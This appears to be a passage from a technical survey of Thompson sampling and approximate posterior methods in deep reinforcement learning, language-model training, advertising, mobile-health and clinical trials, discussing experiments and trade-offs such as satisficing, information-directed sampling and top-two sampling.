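Each head trains towards its own estimate of the next state's value, so uncertainty about a later state can affect earlier choices, as in the example of the clinic and its new treatment. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that a common alternative loses this effect. If the learner describes an earlier state's value by a normal distribution and uses squared error to fit it to independent draws of a later state's value, the fitted variance is zero, however uncertain the later value is.

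The 2016 paper first tested the method on chains of N states, with the large reward at the far end. A learner without deep exploration needs at least about 524,000 episodes on average to master a chain of 30 states, according to the paper's conservative lower bound. Only bootstrapped DQN did well on long chains in runs of 2,000 episodes. Two variants with the same heads failed, one that picked a new head at every step and one that followed the majority vote of the heads.

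On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average. Its peak scores were no better overall. In the paper's table, each method scores higher on 24 games and they tie at Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN got no reward in 200 million. But bootstrapped DQN did not learn properly from this success, and its peak score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human.

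The Atari gains are hard to attribute to posterior sampling. All ten heads trained on all the data, so there was no bootstrap resampling, and the heads differed only in their starting weights and the resulting training targets. Osband and colleagues found that giving each head its own share of the data made little difference. The learner also took random actions, at a rate that fell from 100% to 1% over the first million steps.

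The ten heads together also send a stronger training signal to the shared layers, which acts like a higher learning rate. On 14 games, a normalised measure of reward early in training was 0.35 for DQN, 0.41 for bootstrapped DQN with the signal scaled down to compensate, and 0.62 for bootstrapped DQN without that scaling. Most of the improvement therefore appeared only with the stronger signal, and some of it may be unrelated to exploration.

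### How an ensemble can agree without evidence

The 2018 paper uses an example with eleven data points to show that different starting weights do not reliably make networks disagree. The inputs run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The target is 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. Networks with different starting weights all fit these points exactly, and their predictions also nearly agree far outside the data.

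Resampling the points helps only on one side. About 35% of resamples leave out the last point, so networks trained on different resamples disagree about inputs above 1. At the other end, the points in every resample are all zeros, so the ensemble confidently predicts zero even for inputs far below −1, where it has no data.

A learner that has never seen a reward has this problem in every state. Its heads may all predict zero for every state, including unvisited ones, in which case sampling a head gives the learner no reason to go anywhere new.

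Osband and colleagues solve this by adding a prior function, a second network with fixed random weights, to each member of the ensemble. The member's prediction is the sum of its trainable network and its prior function, and training adjusts only the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. The members therefore agree where they have data, but disagree elsewhere because their prior functions differ. Suppose one member's prior function outputs 0.3 at a familiar state that gives no reward and 0.8 at a new state. Its trainable network learns to output −0.3 at the familiar state, so the member predicts 0 there. If the trainable network also outputs −0.3 at the new state, the member predicts 0.5 there. Another member, with a different prior function, might predict −0.7 at the new state.

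In linear regression with normal noise, this method gives exact posterior draws, for the same reason that RLSVI's random prior guess does. Penalising each network for moving away from random starting weights also gives exact draws in the linear case, but it barely helped in deep networks. The 2018 paper suggests that a penalty on a very large number of weights may have little effect on the few values the network outputs.

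### The deep-sea test

The main test of these methods is a grid of N × N squares, now known as Deep Sea. The learner starts in the top left corner and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. Which of its two actions moves it right varies at random from square to square. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and a learner that moves right at every step also receives a reward of 1 at the end. Every other policy earns zero or less in total, so the learner at first learns to go left. As in the chain of states from the first section, random exploration needs about 2^N episodes.

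Osband and colleagues ran ensembles of 20 small networks on grids of up to 60 × 60, with five random seeds and at most 500,000 episodes. All the bootstrapped ensembles beat random exploration by a wide margin, but only the ensemble with prior functions kept solving the problem as the grid grew. Its learning time on an N × N grid grew roughly as N³, the same rate Osband and Van Roy measured for PSRL on chains. An optimistic DQN did much worse, even though its exploration bonus used the true number of visits to each state.

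The next experiment used a pole that hangs from a cart. The learner earns a reward only while it keeps the pole upright and centred, and it is penalized for every movement of the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward. If the scale of the prior functions was too small, the learner soon learned to keep the cart still, and if it was too large, the random values took a long time to wear off. The user still has to choose this scale. The ensemble also needs 20 trainable networks and 20 fixed ones, although they can run in parallel.

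### Randomness that does not represent uncertainty

Dropout seems to offer a much cheaper draw. It switches off a random part of a network, originally to prevent overfitting, so each random choice gives a different prediction. But the spread of these predictions does not shrink as data accumulate. The 2018 paper works this out for a network that estimates a single average μ as the sum of d units, each of which stays on with probability p. The standard deviation of its predictions is

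μ · √((1 − p)/(dp)).

The number of observations does not appear in this formula. With 100 units and p = 1/2, the standard deviation is always 10% of the estimate. If two arms have success rates of 0.50 and 0.55, and the learner draws an estimate for each in this way, it picks the worse arm about a quarter of the time, however long it runs. It therefore loses about 125 successes in every 10,000 rounds compared with always picking the better arm.

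Distributional reinforcement learning learns a distribution of returns instead of an average. That distribution describes randomness in the returns, which remains however much the learner knows, so samples from it are not posterior draws. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. A learner that knows this should always choose the first action. If it draws from each action's reward distribution and picks the action with the higher draw, it chooses the second action half the time and loses an average of 0.2 per round.

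### A Bayesian last layer

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared the main approximations on contextual bandits, including variational inference, dropout, bootstrapped ensembles, noisy weights and several forms of Langevin sampling. Many methods that had done well in supervised learning, where the data are fixed, did worse when the learner had to act on its own uncertainty. Dropout, noisy weights and bootstrapping helped a lot on some problems but failed on artificial problems that were hard to explore.

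The comparison suggests that variational inference and Langevin sampling converge too slowly for bandit problems. Both methods adjust a network's features and its uncertainty together, which takes many training steps, and a bandit learner has to act before they converge. If its uncertainty estimates are wrong at that point, it collects the wrong data, which affects all its later estimates.

The most reliable method in the comparison avoids this by separating the two jobs. It trains an ordinary network to predict rewards, uses the outputs of the last hidden layer as features, and runs an exact Bayesian linear regression on them for each action. With 100 features, each draw requires sampling 100 correlated normal numbers per action. The regression updates immediately after each result, while the network retrains only occasionally. After each retraining, the learner must recompute the features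 of all its past data.

A Bayesian last layer treats the network's features as known, which is a serious weakness when the learner must reach states it has never visited. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) tested a DQN with a Bayesian last layer on a 20 × 20 deep-sea grid, and the DQN found the reward in none of ten runs. Vashishtha attributes this to the network being trained only on unrewarded states, which leads it to give new states features close to zero. The standard deviation of a prediction is proportional to the length of the feature vector, so predictions for unvisited states have almost no uncertainty.

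Vashishtha found a similar failure on the wheel bandit, one of the artificial problems from the 2018 comparison. Each context is a random point in a disk, and one safe arm always gives a reward of 1. The other four give nothing in the inner 81% of the disk, but in the outer ring one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives 50. Always choosing the safe arm leads to a regret of about 14,000 over 1,500 rounds. The Bayesian last layer had a regret of 9,592, more than epsilon-greedy (6,895) and a bootstrapped ensemble with prior functions (4,309). Vashishtha's own learner had the lowest regret, 2,803.

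### Judging uncertainty by joint predictions

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot show whether a network distinguishes randomness from missing knowledge. Suppose it predicts that a drug has a 50% chance of curing any one patient. If the drug is known to cure half of all patients, the chance that it cures two patients in a row is 25%. If it cures either everyone or no one, with equal probability, that chance is 50%. In the second case, treating one patient shows which possibility is true, so trying the drug is much more useful. Only a prediction for both patients together distinguishes the two cases, because the prediction for each patient alone is 50% in both.

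*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses joint predictions of this kind to judge uncertainty, and it introduces the epinet, a small network attached to a large one that improves these predictions with little extra computation. An epinet takes a random vector as an extra input, and the predictions change with that vector. A learner can make a posterior draw by choosing one vector and keeping it for a whole episode. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two members of that ensemble. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that epinets also had a large advantage on images unlike those in the training data, while using little more computation than the original network.

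These experiments measure predictions about images that someone else chose. Good joint predictions are closer to what Thompson sampling needs than ordinary accuracy is, but the learner must also be uncertain about states that its past choices kept it from seeing.

### When a narrower posterior does better

A better approximation of the posterior should improve exploration if the prior and the likelihood are right. van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found that in deep Q-learning they are not. Their learner runs ten Markov chains, which move through the space of network weights in small random steps, as Langevin sampling does. It draws one set of weights, uses it to act for a batch of environment steps, then draws again.

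They raised the posterior density to the power 1/τ and varied the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the learner samples from the posterior. Lower temperatures narrow the distribution, and at τ = 0 each chain only searches for the most probable weights. Lowering the temperature is the opposite of the widening that protects linear Thompson sampling in the worst case.

On small versions of four Atari games, lower temperatures gave higher scores, averaged over 50 runs, even on Breakout, where the learner's settings were tuned at τ = 1. On Deep Sea, where too little uncertainty should be most harmful, ten separate point estimates still did better than ten samples from the posterior.

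One cause is the standard normal prior on the weights. van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-networks on 18 tasks and found that extreme weights were much more common than a normal distribution predicts. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted better. About one in 290 draws from it falls more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 16,000 for the normal. Switching to a Laplace prior raised scores at τ = 1 without retuning. A prior learned from the weights of networks trained on other tasks raised them further, and on three of the four games it almost closed the gap between τ = 1 and τ = 0.

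The likelihood is harder to fix. Bayesian Q-learning usually treats the difference between a value and its target as normally distributed noise. Van der Vaart and colleagues ran statistical tests of this assumption on 19 tasks and rejected it on all of them, and the shape of the distribution varied widely between tasks. In a task without randomness, there may be no noise once the network is fully trained.

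They also gave the learner a likelihood fitted to the errors of a fully trained network on the same game. With this likelihood, the true posterior beat the point estimates on three games, and neither learned anything on the fourth. Both did much worse than with the crude normal likelihood, probably because a likelihood with a sharp peak is too hard to optimise. In deep Q-learning, the likelihood is also the training loss, so a choice that makes the posterior more accurate can make the network harder to train.

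### One network and imaginary data

Vashishtha's method puts the prior on the data instead of the weights. It describes the unknown distribution of transitions by a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to infinitely many possible outcomes. Before each episode, the learner:

1. invents 50 imaginary transitions, each with a random state, action, reward and next state, and gives them random weights
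2. mixes them with randomly weighted batches of real transitions
3. trains a single network on the mixture for about half as many steps as the episode will last
4. acts on that network, without changing it, until the episode ends.

The imaginary transitions serve the same purpose as a prior function. They give the network nonzero targets to fit in places the learner has not visited, and they change from one episode to the next.

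This learner solved a 20 × 20 deep-sea grid in all ten runs, after an average of 602 episodes, compared with 5,210 for an ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions. It took 5 seconds of computing time on one processor core, and the ensemble took 103. Without the imaginary transitions, the method failed in every run. With them, it also solved a 50 × 50 grid in about 1,925 episodes, and its learning time grew like N^1.45. The paper contrasts this with the ensemble's N³, but that rate comes from the 2018 test, in which the action that moved right varied from square to square rather than only from row to row, as in Vashishtha's grids.

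Vashishtha's method departs from Bayes' rule by counting a real transition only to the extent that it surprises the network, so thousands of episodes that all end in the same predictable failure hardly reduce the influence of the prior. Under the exact posterior, 100,000 stored transitions would leave the imaginary ones with only about 0.003% of the total weight, and the learner would stop exploring.

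The prior is also deliberately optimistic. Its imaginary rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5, while only one of the 210 squares the learner can reach in the 20 × 20 grid pays a positive reward. The learner never found the goal when the imaginary rewards came from a normal distribution with mean zero, but it succeeded in every run, after an average of 612 episodes, when each reward was the highest of ten draws from that distribution, which raised the mean to about 1.54.

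Results on the other tasks are mixed. On a ten-state chain, Vashishtha's learner had less than a quarter of the ensemble's regret, but the prior there gave the correct action an average reward of 1 and the wrong one an average of 0, so the learner found the goal in the first episode of every run. On RiverSwim, it needed 27 episodes, compared with 7 for PSRL. On a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it took 17 episodes, about the same as bootstrapped DQN.

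### Language models

Training a language model by reinforcement learning is usually a contextual bandit problem. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and a test or a judge gives the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, generates several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, turn GRPO into an approximate form of Thompson sampling. They start from the fact that a policy can stand in for a reward estimate. Suppose training maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. The best policy then satisfies

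reward of answer a = β · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant,

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference. The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another implies that the first is worth about 0.14 more. An ensemble of policies is therefore also an ensemble of reward estimates, and the learner does not need a separate reward model.

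The 16 policies in POETS share almost the whole network and differ only by a small adjustment to the final layer, because keeping 16 copies of a large model would take far too much memory and computing time. Each policy weights each answer by a random whole number with mean 1, so it ignores about 37% of the answers and counts some more than once. To generate an answer, the learner picks one policy at random and uses it for the whole answer. For a model with eight billion parameters, the method added 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to peak memory.

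Menet and colleagues tested POETS on protein design, molecules, quantum circuits, competition mathematics and programming. It usually found good solutions in fewer attempts than GRPO, and it gained more from reusing old data. On 175 programming problems, training used each problem's two or three public tests. GRPO overfitted to these tests, while the gains from POETS carried over to the hidden tests. This is evidence of less overfitting but not necessarily of better exploration, because averaging over models trained on different resamples often reduces overfitting even when the learner chooses none of its own data.

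The 16 policies also start out identical and have no prior functions, so the example with eleven points applies to them. If every answer to a hard problem fails, all the rewards are zero however the policies weight them, so those results don't make the policies disagree. POETS can direct exploration among answers that earn different rewards, but it has no obvious way to find the first success.

The paper also compares POETS with two other ways of combining Thompson sampling and language models. ToSFiT keeps a separate Gaussian-process model of the reward and trains the language model towards the answers that Thompson sampling would choose using that model. FIBO does not change the language model's weights, but prompts it with the best candidates so far and their scores and asks for new ones. The language model itself therefore has to do something like posterior sampling as it reads the prompt.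 Menet and colleagues found both methods less consistent than POETS across tasks.

Posterior sampling does not appear to be standard in training leading language models. Qwen3's developers used a variant of GRPO, which Menet and colleagues describe as exploring without any measure of the model's uncertainty. DeepSeek's models also rely on GRPO. Companies that do not publish their training methods may use something different.

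### Which assumptions each method breaks

The Bayesian guarantee for PSRL requires an exact posterior, a correct prior, exact planning and one fixed draw per episode. All the methods above approximate the posterior and use a convenient prior, and most also violate at least one of the other two conditions.

| Method | Posterior | Prior | Planning | Draw fixed for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
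| Bootstrapped DQN | Ten heads, with the same data on Atari | Random starting weights | Incomplete Q-learning | Same head, but its weights keep changing on Atari |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 20 networks on different data | Random functions unrelated to the task | Incomplete Q-learning | Same network |
| Bayesian last layer | Exact only if the features are right | Normal, on the last layer | Trivial in a bandit | One round in a bandit |
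| Epinet | One trained network with a random input | Depends on the design | Depends on the learner that uses it | Possible |
| Markov chains over weights (van der Vaart and colleagues) | Ten approximate samples | Normal, which fits poorly | Incomplete Q-learning | A batch of steps |
| Imaginary data (Vashishtha) | Counts only surprising data | Deliberately optimistic | Incomplete Q-learning | Yes |
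| POETS | 16 final layers on reweighted data | All policies start the same | Incomplete policy training | Yes, one policy per answer |

### Approximate posteriors or persistent disagreement

These methods may succeed because their draws are close enough to posterior samples. The posterior may also be irrelevant, and any group of networks that disagree might do as well, provided the learner follows one of them for a whole episode.

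Several results favour the second explanation. Bootstrapped DQN did well on Atari without resampling. Prior functions are random networks that express no real belief about the task. On Deep Sea, point estimates beat samples from the posterior, although the samples should have been the better approximation.

But following one sampled network for a whole episode is not enough to solve large Deep Sea grids. Osband and colleagues also tried dropout with one mask kept for each episode, and it still failed. The disagreement between dropout masks never shrinks, so the learner keeps making mistakes in states it has visited often. The bootstrapped ensemble without prior functions also failed, although it followed one network per episode. Its networks can make similar predictions about states the learner has never visited.

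In the methods that succeeded on large grids, some draws are optimistic about unfamiliar states, and disagreement among the draws shrinks where data accumulate. The worst-case proofs for linear Thompson sampling and RLSVI use the same two properties and do not require the draws to come from the posterior. Vashishtha's experiments with different reward priors also suggest that optimism matters more than the prior's shape. Two differently shaped optimistic priors took 602 and 612 episodes, while a prior with mean zero failed.

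There is also some evidence that the posterior's accuracy matters. In the experiments by van der Vaart and colleagues, better priors improved the posterior samples but hardly changed the point estimates. In POETS, the variance of the ensemble's reward estimates closely tracked their squared error on molecular design, so the ensemble's disagreement carries information about what the model has yet to learn. None of these studies separates the two explanations, which would require varying the posterior's accuracy while keeping both optimism and the rate of shrinkage the same.

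## Where Thompson sampling is justified and where it is not

Thompson sampling works best when the learner makes many decisions and each mistake does little harm and can be reversed. The learner must also be able to sample from its posterior, at least approximately, and the actions that might be best must also be the most informative. Online advertising meets all these conditions. A large site chooses adverts millions of times a day, a poor choice loses it a click, and showing an advert is the most direct way to learn its click rate.

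### Advertising and recommendation

Chapelle and Li's experiments in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* made the rule popular. In their display-advertising test, a learner chose from 66,373 adverts for about 13,000 page visits an hour over four days. It predicted clicks with a logistic model of about 17 million weights and treated each weight as an independent normal variable. This posterior is crude, but its 95% intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time. Thompson sampling had a click-rate regret of 3.8%, against 4.1% for the best version of UCB, 5.0% for both greedy choice and the best epsilon-greedy rule, and 32% for random choice. The visits and adverts were real, but Chapelle and Li simulated the clicks from a logistic model like the learner's own, so the test does not show what happens when the model is wrong.

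Their second test used real clicks. For a week in 2009, Yahoo's front page showed some visitors a random article from a pool of about 20, which produced a log of 34 million visits. Researchers can test an algorithm on such a log by counting only the visits where its choice matches the article the visitor saw. UCB did well when results arrived every 10 minutes, but its click rate fell sharply as the delay grew. With a delay of an hour, Thompson sampling was significantly better.

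Delay hurts UCB more because it repeats the same choice until new results arrive. In a simulation with ten items and a million steps, Chapelle and Li varied the number of steps between updates:

| Steps between updates | Regret of UCB | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Recent deployments also update in batches. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, used Thompson sampling at Meta to test 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million people in three batches. They then used the measured open rates to simulate a test of 40 versions on 100,000 people. Thompson sampling's open rate fell short of the best version's by 15.6% of the average open rate of the human-written emails, compared with 44.2% when the versions were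 sent to equal numbers of people. Both methods reliably found a version that beat the best human-written one, so Thompson sampling reduced the opens lost during the test but did not improve the final choice.

The prior matters more when results are delayed. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Roblox, a gaming platform, that chooses the thumbnail pictures for games. Suppose the best current thumbnail has a success rate of almost exactly 5%. A new thumbnail with a uniform prior beats it in 95% of draws, so it would get 95% of the traffic until its first results arrived, three to seven hours later. Roblox's existing system instead erased the history of every thumbnail in a game whenever a new one arrived, and restarted them all from a uniform prior.

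Zhao and colleagues kept the old data and set the prior so that a new thumbnail had either a 3% or a 10% chance of beating the current best. In a 20-day experiment, the share of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 50.6% with the 10% setting. All groups used Thompson sampling, so the gain came from better priors and from keeping old data. New thumbnails won equally often under both settings. Roblox chose 10% partly because game creators could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards, so the prior no longer represented anyone's beliefs about thumbnails.

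### Mobile-health trials

Health apps also make frequent, low-stakes decisions. In Oralytics, a toothbrushing trial, a learning algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, according to *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity. It treats the same kind of decision as a contextual bandit and uses Thompson sampling. The context includes the time of day, the weather and the person's recent activity.

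Thompson sampling's random choices produce data that researchers can use to estimate causal effects, a benefit that regret does not measure. Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) note in *Generator-Mediated Bandits* that designers of such trials often choose Thompson sampling for this reason. If the algorithm sent a message with probability 0.2 on some occasion, an analyst can count that occasion five times when estimating the effect of always sending it. UCB makes deterministic choices, so it provides no such probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the design of the second and third HeartSteps trials probably reduced short-term reward in exchange for data that would help design the next trial.

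The most favourable health outcome comes from DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial of text messages for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, report that daily steps rose by 19% in the group whose messages Thompson sampling chose, 1.6% in the group sent random messages, and 3.9% in a control group that received only a weekly question about mood.

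This evidence is weak. The researchers had planned for 276 participants but analysed 168, and left out people with fewer than 28 days of step data. The Thompson sampling group also started with the lowest step count. The algorithm skipped the motivational message only 9% of the time, compared with 24% in the random group, so some of the gain may come from sending more messages, which a fixed rule could do just as well.

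A much larger trial, which chose messages with an epsilon-greedy rule, found a smaller effect. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,711 Fitbit users. After two months, users whose messages were chosen by the rule walked 210 more steps a day than people who received no messages. In the first month they also walked 218 more steps a day than people who received random messages, but this difference was no longer significant in the second month. These results suggest that DIAMANTE's 19% is too large to be the effect of message choice alone. However, this trial did not test Thompson sampling, and DIAMANTE did not compare it with another learning rule.

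### When greedy choice is enough

Exploration is wasteful if the learner gets the same information without it. An investor too small to move prices can see every share's return without buying any, and so has no reason to buy an unpromising share as an experiment.

In a contextual bandit, changes in the context can lead even a greedy learner to explore. Russo and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which the reward is the context z times an unknown weight for the chosen action, plus noise. Suppose z is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the current estimates of the weights are 1 and 0.5. A greedy learner takes the first action when z is positive and the second when it is negative, so it tries both about equally often and keeps improving both estimates.

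If z can only be 0 or 1, this no longer works, because a greedy learner that underestimates the second weight may take the first action whenever z is 1 and never correct the mistake. The same can happen if each action has an advantage or disadvantage that does not depend on the context. News recommendation has both features, because the contexts include yes-or-no facts about the reader and some articles are more popular than others.

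In Chapelle and Li's advertising test, greedy choice did far better than random choice, probably because the pages and users varied so much. Thompson sampling still had about a quarter less regret than greedy choice. Halving the standard deviation of the draws, which reduces exploration, lowered the regret slightly, from 3.81% to 3.72%. A site with varied traffic should therefore include a greedy rule in its tests and check that the rule keeps trying every action.

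### When there is no time to find the best action

Thompson sampling keeps searching for the best action even when the search loses more reward than it gains. Suppose a learner has a million possible actions and 1,000 rounds. Each action always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In each round, some untried action almost certainly has a higher draw than the best action found so far. Thompson sampling therefore tries a new action in nearly every round, earns 0.5 per round on average, and has a total regret of about 500.

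A learner that settles on the first action with a reward of at least 0.95 does much better. It rejects 19 actions on average, losing about 10 in total, and then loses about 0.025 per round for the rest of the run, so its regret is about 35. Settling for a good enough action is called satisficing. Russo and colleagues describe a version of Thompson sampling that aims for an action within a chosen distance of the best.

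The user has to choose that distance, and it should depend on the time available. In this example, with T rounds and a tolerance of ε, the regret is about 1/(2ε) while the learner searches and εT/2 afterwards. Total regret is smallest when ε is about 1/√T, or 0.03 for 1,000 rounds. With a million rounds it would be 0.001, and a longer search would be worthwhile.

### Informative actions that are never best

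Suppose one of 100 actions gives a reward of 1, the other 99 give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. There is also an extra action that gives 1/(2i) if action i is the good one. Its reward is never more than 1/2, but it reveals i immediately. Thompson sampling never takes it, because it is not the best action under any hypothesis. The learner makes 49.5 wrong tries on average, as it would without the extra action. A learner that starts with the extra action loses about 0.97 of reward on average in that step and then makes no mistakes.

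The convex bandit with a million corners had the same problem. UCB usually has it too, because once its upper bounds reflect that an action cannot be best, that action never has the highest one. More data does not help until the learner happens to find the right action.

The problem also arises in more ordinary settings. Suppose a shop can show a customer ten products at once, and the customer belongs to one of 100 types, each preferring its own kind of product. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would show only products for that type, so Thompson sampling fills each display with products for a single type. A mixed display would test ten types at once. If customers reliably pick and praise a product for their type whenever they see one, mixed displays find the right group of ten types in at most ten rounds.

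### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that deals with this directly. For each action a, the learner computes Δ(a), its expected regret in this round, and g(a), the information it expects to gain about which action is best. It then chooses probabilities π(a) for the actions that minimise

(Σ π(a) · Δ(a))² / Σ π(a) · g(a).

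This is the information ratio from the analysis of Thompson sampling, but here the learner computes and minimises it. In the example with 100 candidates, the extra action has an expected regret of 0.97 and an information gain of log 100, or 4.6, so its ratio is about 0.21. An ordinary candidate has an expected regret of 0.99 and a gain of 0.056, which give a ratio of 17.5, so the learner takes the extra action.

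The best distribution never needs more than two actions. If we plot each action with its expected regret on one axis and its information gain on the other, the mixtures of actions fill the polygon that these points span. The lowest ratio is on the polygon's edge, and each side joins two actions.

A medical example shows why the learner may need to mix. A standard treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures 75% with probability 0.1 and 25% with probability 0.9. The standard treatment has an expected regret of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and teaches the doctor nothing. The new one has an expected regret of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If the doctor uses the new treatment with probability q, the ratio is proportional to

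(0.025 + 0.2q)² / q,

which is smallest at q = 1/8. Thompson sampling would use it one time in ten. If the doctor instead chose the standard treatment with certainty, the posterior would not change and the doctor would choose it forever.

A rule that assigns value to a result only if it could change the next decision would also fail here, because one cure raises the probability that the new treatment is better from 0.1 to 0.25, which is not enough to make it the preferred choice. Information-directed sampling assigns value to this partial evidence.

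In every round, the information ratio of information-directed sampling is at most that of Thompson sampling with the same posterior, so any regret bound for Thompson sampling that relies on bounding this ratio also holds for information-directed sampling. Lower regret is not guaranteed on every problem, because information-directed sampling looks only one step ahead. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, it had lower regret than both Thompson sampling and UCB, even in standard bandits where those rules already do well.

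Information-directed sampling takes more computation than Thompson sampling, which needs one draw from the posterior and one optimisation per round. It requires the information gain of every action, which means working out how each possible result would change the probability that each action is best. Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that this can be very demanding when there are many actions, and they use approximations for some problems. The extra computation makes sense when the designer can identify an informative action that is never best. If there is only one such action, such as a diagnostic test, it may be simpler to take it at the start and then use Thompson sampling.

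### When the aim is to pick a winner

Many experiments end with a single decision, such as which design to launch. The quality of that decision may matter much more than regret during the experiment. Thompson sampling is poorly suited to such experiments because, once one option looks best, it chooses that option almost every time and collects little more data on the others.

If two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, a learner that matches the Lai–Robbins rate pulls the worse arm about 450 times in 10,000 rounds. The estimated difference between the success rates then has a standard error of about 0.024. Splitting the pulls equally would give a standard error of 0.010 over the same 10,000 rounds, and would reach 0.024 after only about 1,700.

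Top-two sampling fixes this with a small change. The learner draws a hypothesis and notes the best arm under it. It then keeps drawing until a different arm comes out best, and tosses a coin to decide which of the two to test. Suppose three arms have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 of being best. Thompson sampling divides the next tests in those proportions. Top-two sampling gives the arms about 50%, 40% and 10%, so the closest rival gets five times as many tests as under Thompson sampling.

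Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptivity and Confounding in Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, prove that when conditions are stable, their version of top-two sampling makes the posterior probability of the best arm approach 1 exponentially, at the fastest possible rate in the long run. Regret during the experiment is higher, because about half the tests go to arms the learner believes are worse. Top-two sampling is therefore better than Thompson sampling for a short test before a long launch, but Thompson sampling is better for a test that never ends.

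### When the best action keeps changing

The standard posterior gives last year's results the same weight as this morning's. Suppose an advert has had 600 clicks from 1,000 showings, and its click rate then drops to 0.3. Another advert has a known rate of 0.5. The first advert's posterior mean stays above 0.5 for another 500 showings, which loses about 100 clicks compared with showing the second. If the learner used only the last 200 results, the average would drop below 0.5 after about 67 showings. Roblox's system uses a seven-day window.

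A learner that discards old results also has to keep retesting adverts it rejected long ago, so its regret never levels off. If changes come faster than the learner can detect them, testing is pointless. For example, an article that is taken down after an hour is not worth testing if its clicks take an hour to arrive. Russo and colleagues suggest exploring less in such problems, for the same reason that a short horizon favours settling for a good enough action.

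Changes that the learner can see are much easier to handle. In Chapelle and Li's simulation of delays, a new item with a fresh prior replaced an old one about once every 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling's regret works out to about 9 clicks per replacement when results arrived immediately, and about 59 when they arrived every 1,000 steps.

### Clinical trials

In a clinical trial, giving fewer patients the worse treatment also weakens the evidence. The blood-pressure trial described earlier needs 190 patients per group. If we assume equal variation in both groups, the same power with unequal groups requires these numbers:

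| Share on the better treatment | Patients in the trial | Patients on the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 190 |
| 80% | 594 | 119 |
| 90% | 1,056 | 106 |

Giving 80% of patients the better treatment saves 71 people from the worse one but requires 214 more patients. Going from 80% to 90% saves only 13 more, and no split can bring the number who get the worse treatment below 95. These figures are too favourable to adaptive designs because they assume that doctors use the better split from the first patient. In a real trial, doctors have to learn which treatment is better, and they may give more patients the worse one for a while.

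Whether this is worthwhile depends on the patients outside the trial. Saving 71 people is a clear gain if the disease is rare and almost everyone who has it is in the trial. If the disease is common, a longer trial delays the answer for everyone else, and the gain disappears once the delay leaves more than 71 of them on the worse treatment. The case for adapting is stronger with several treatments, because moving patients away from clearly poor options leaves more patients for comparing the good ones.

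Drift is a more serious danger than lost power, because it can produce a false result. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but patients who join late are less ill, so the cure rate is 40% in the first half of the trial and 60% in the second. Each half has 1,000 patients. After early bad luck, treatment B's share of patients falls from 50% in the first half to 20% in the second. Overall, A cures 52% of its patients and B only 46%, because more of A's patients joined late. If the shares had stayed constant, both would cure the same proportion on average.

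Qin and Russo propose deconfounded Thompson sampling as a remedy. The learner includes the changing conditions in its model and looks for the treatment that is best on average over the whole population, instead of the one that is best today. It also uses top-two sampling. Their bound on the quality of the final decision does not depend on the order in which the conditions occur. For example, if results depend on the day of the week, the learner may keep the groups roughly equal until it has data from a whole week. The method protects only against changes that the model includes, whereas constant shares also protect against changes that nobody thought of.

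Adaptive allocation complicates the analysis even without drift. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients, and doctors give it to a second patient only if the first recovers. Its observed cure rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because testing stops after an initial failure, so no later patient can raise the rate. Thompson sampling creates a milder bias of the same kind. A Bayesian analysis does not need to correct for this if its model is right. Otherwise, analysts can weight each patient by the inverse of the recorded probability of the treatment they received, but a patient who had a 1% chance of it then counts 100 times, so the estimate can be very noisy. Setting a minimum probability for each treatment reduces the noise.

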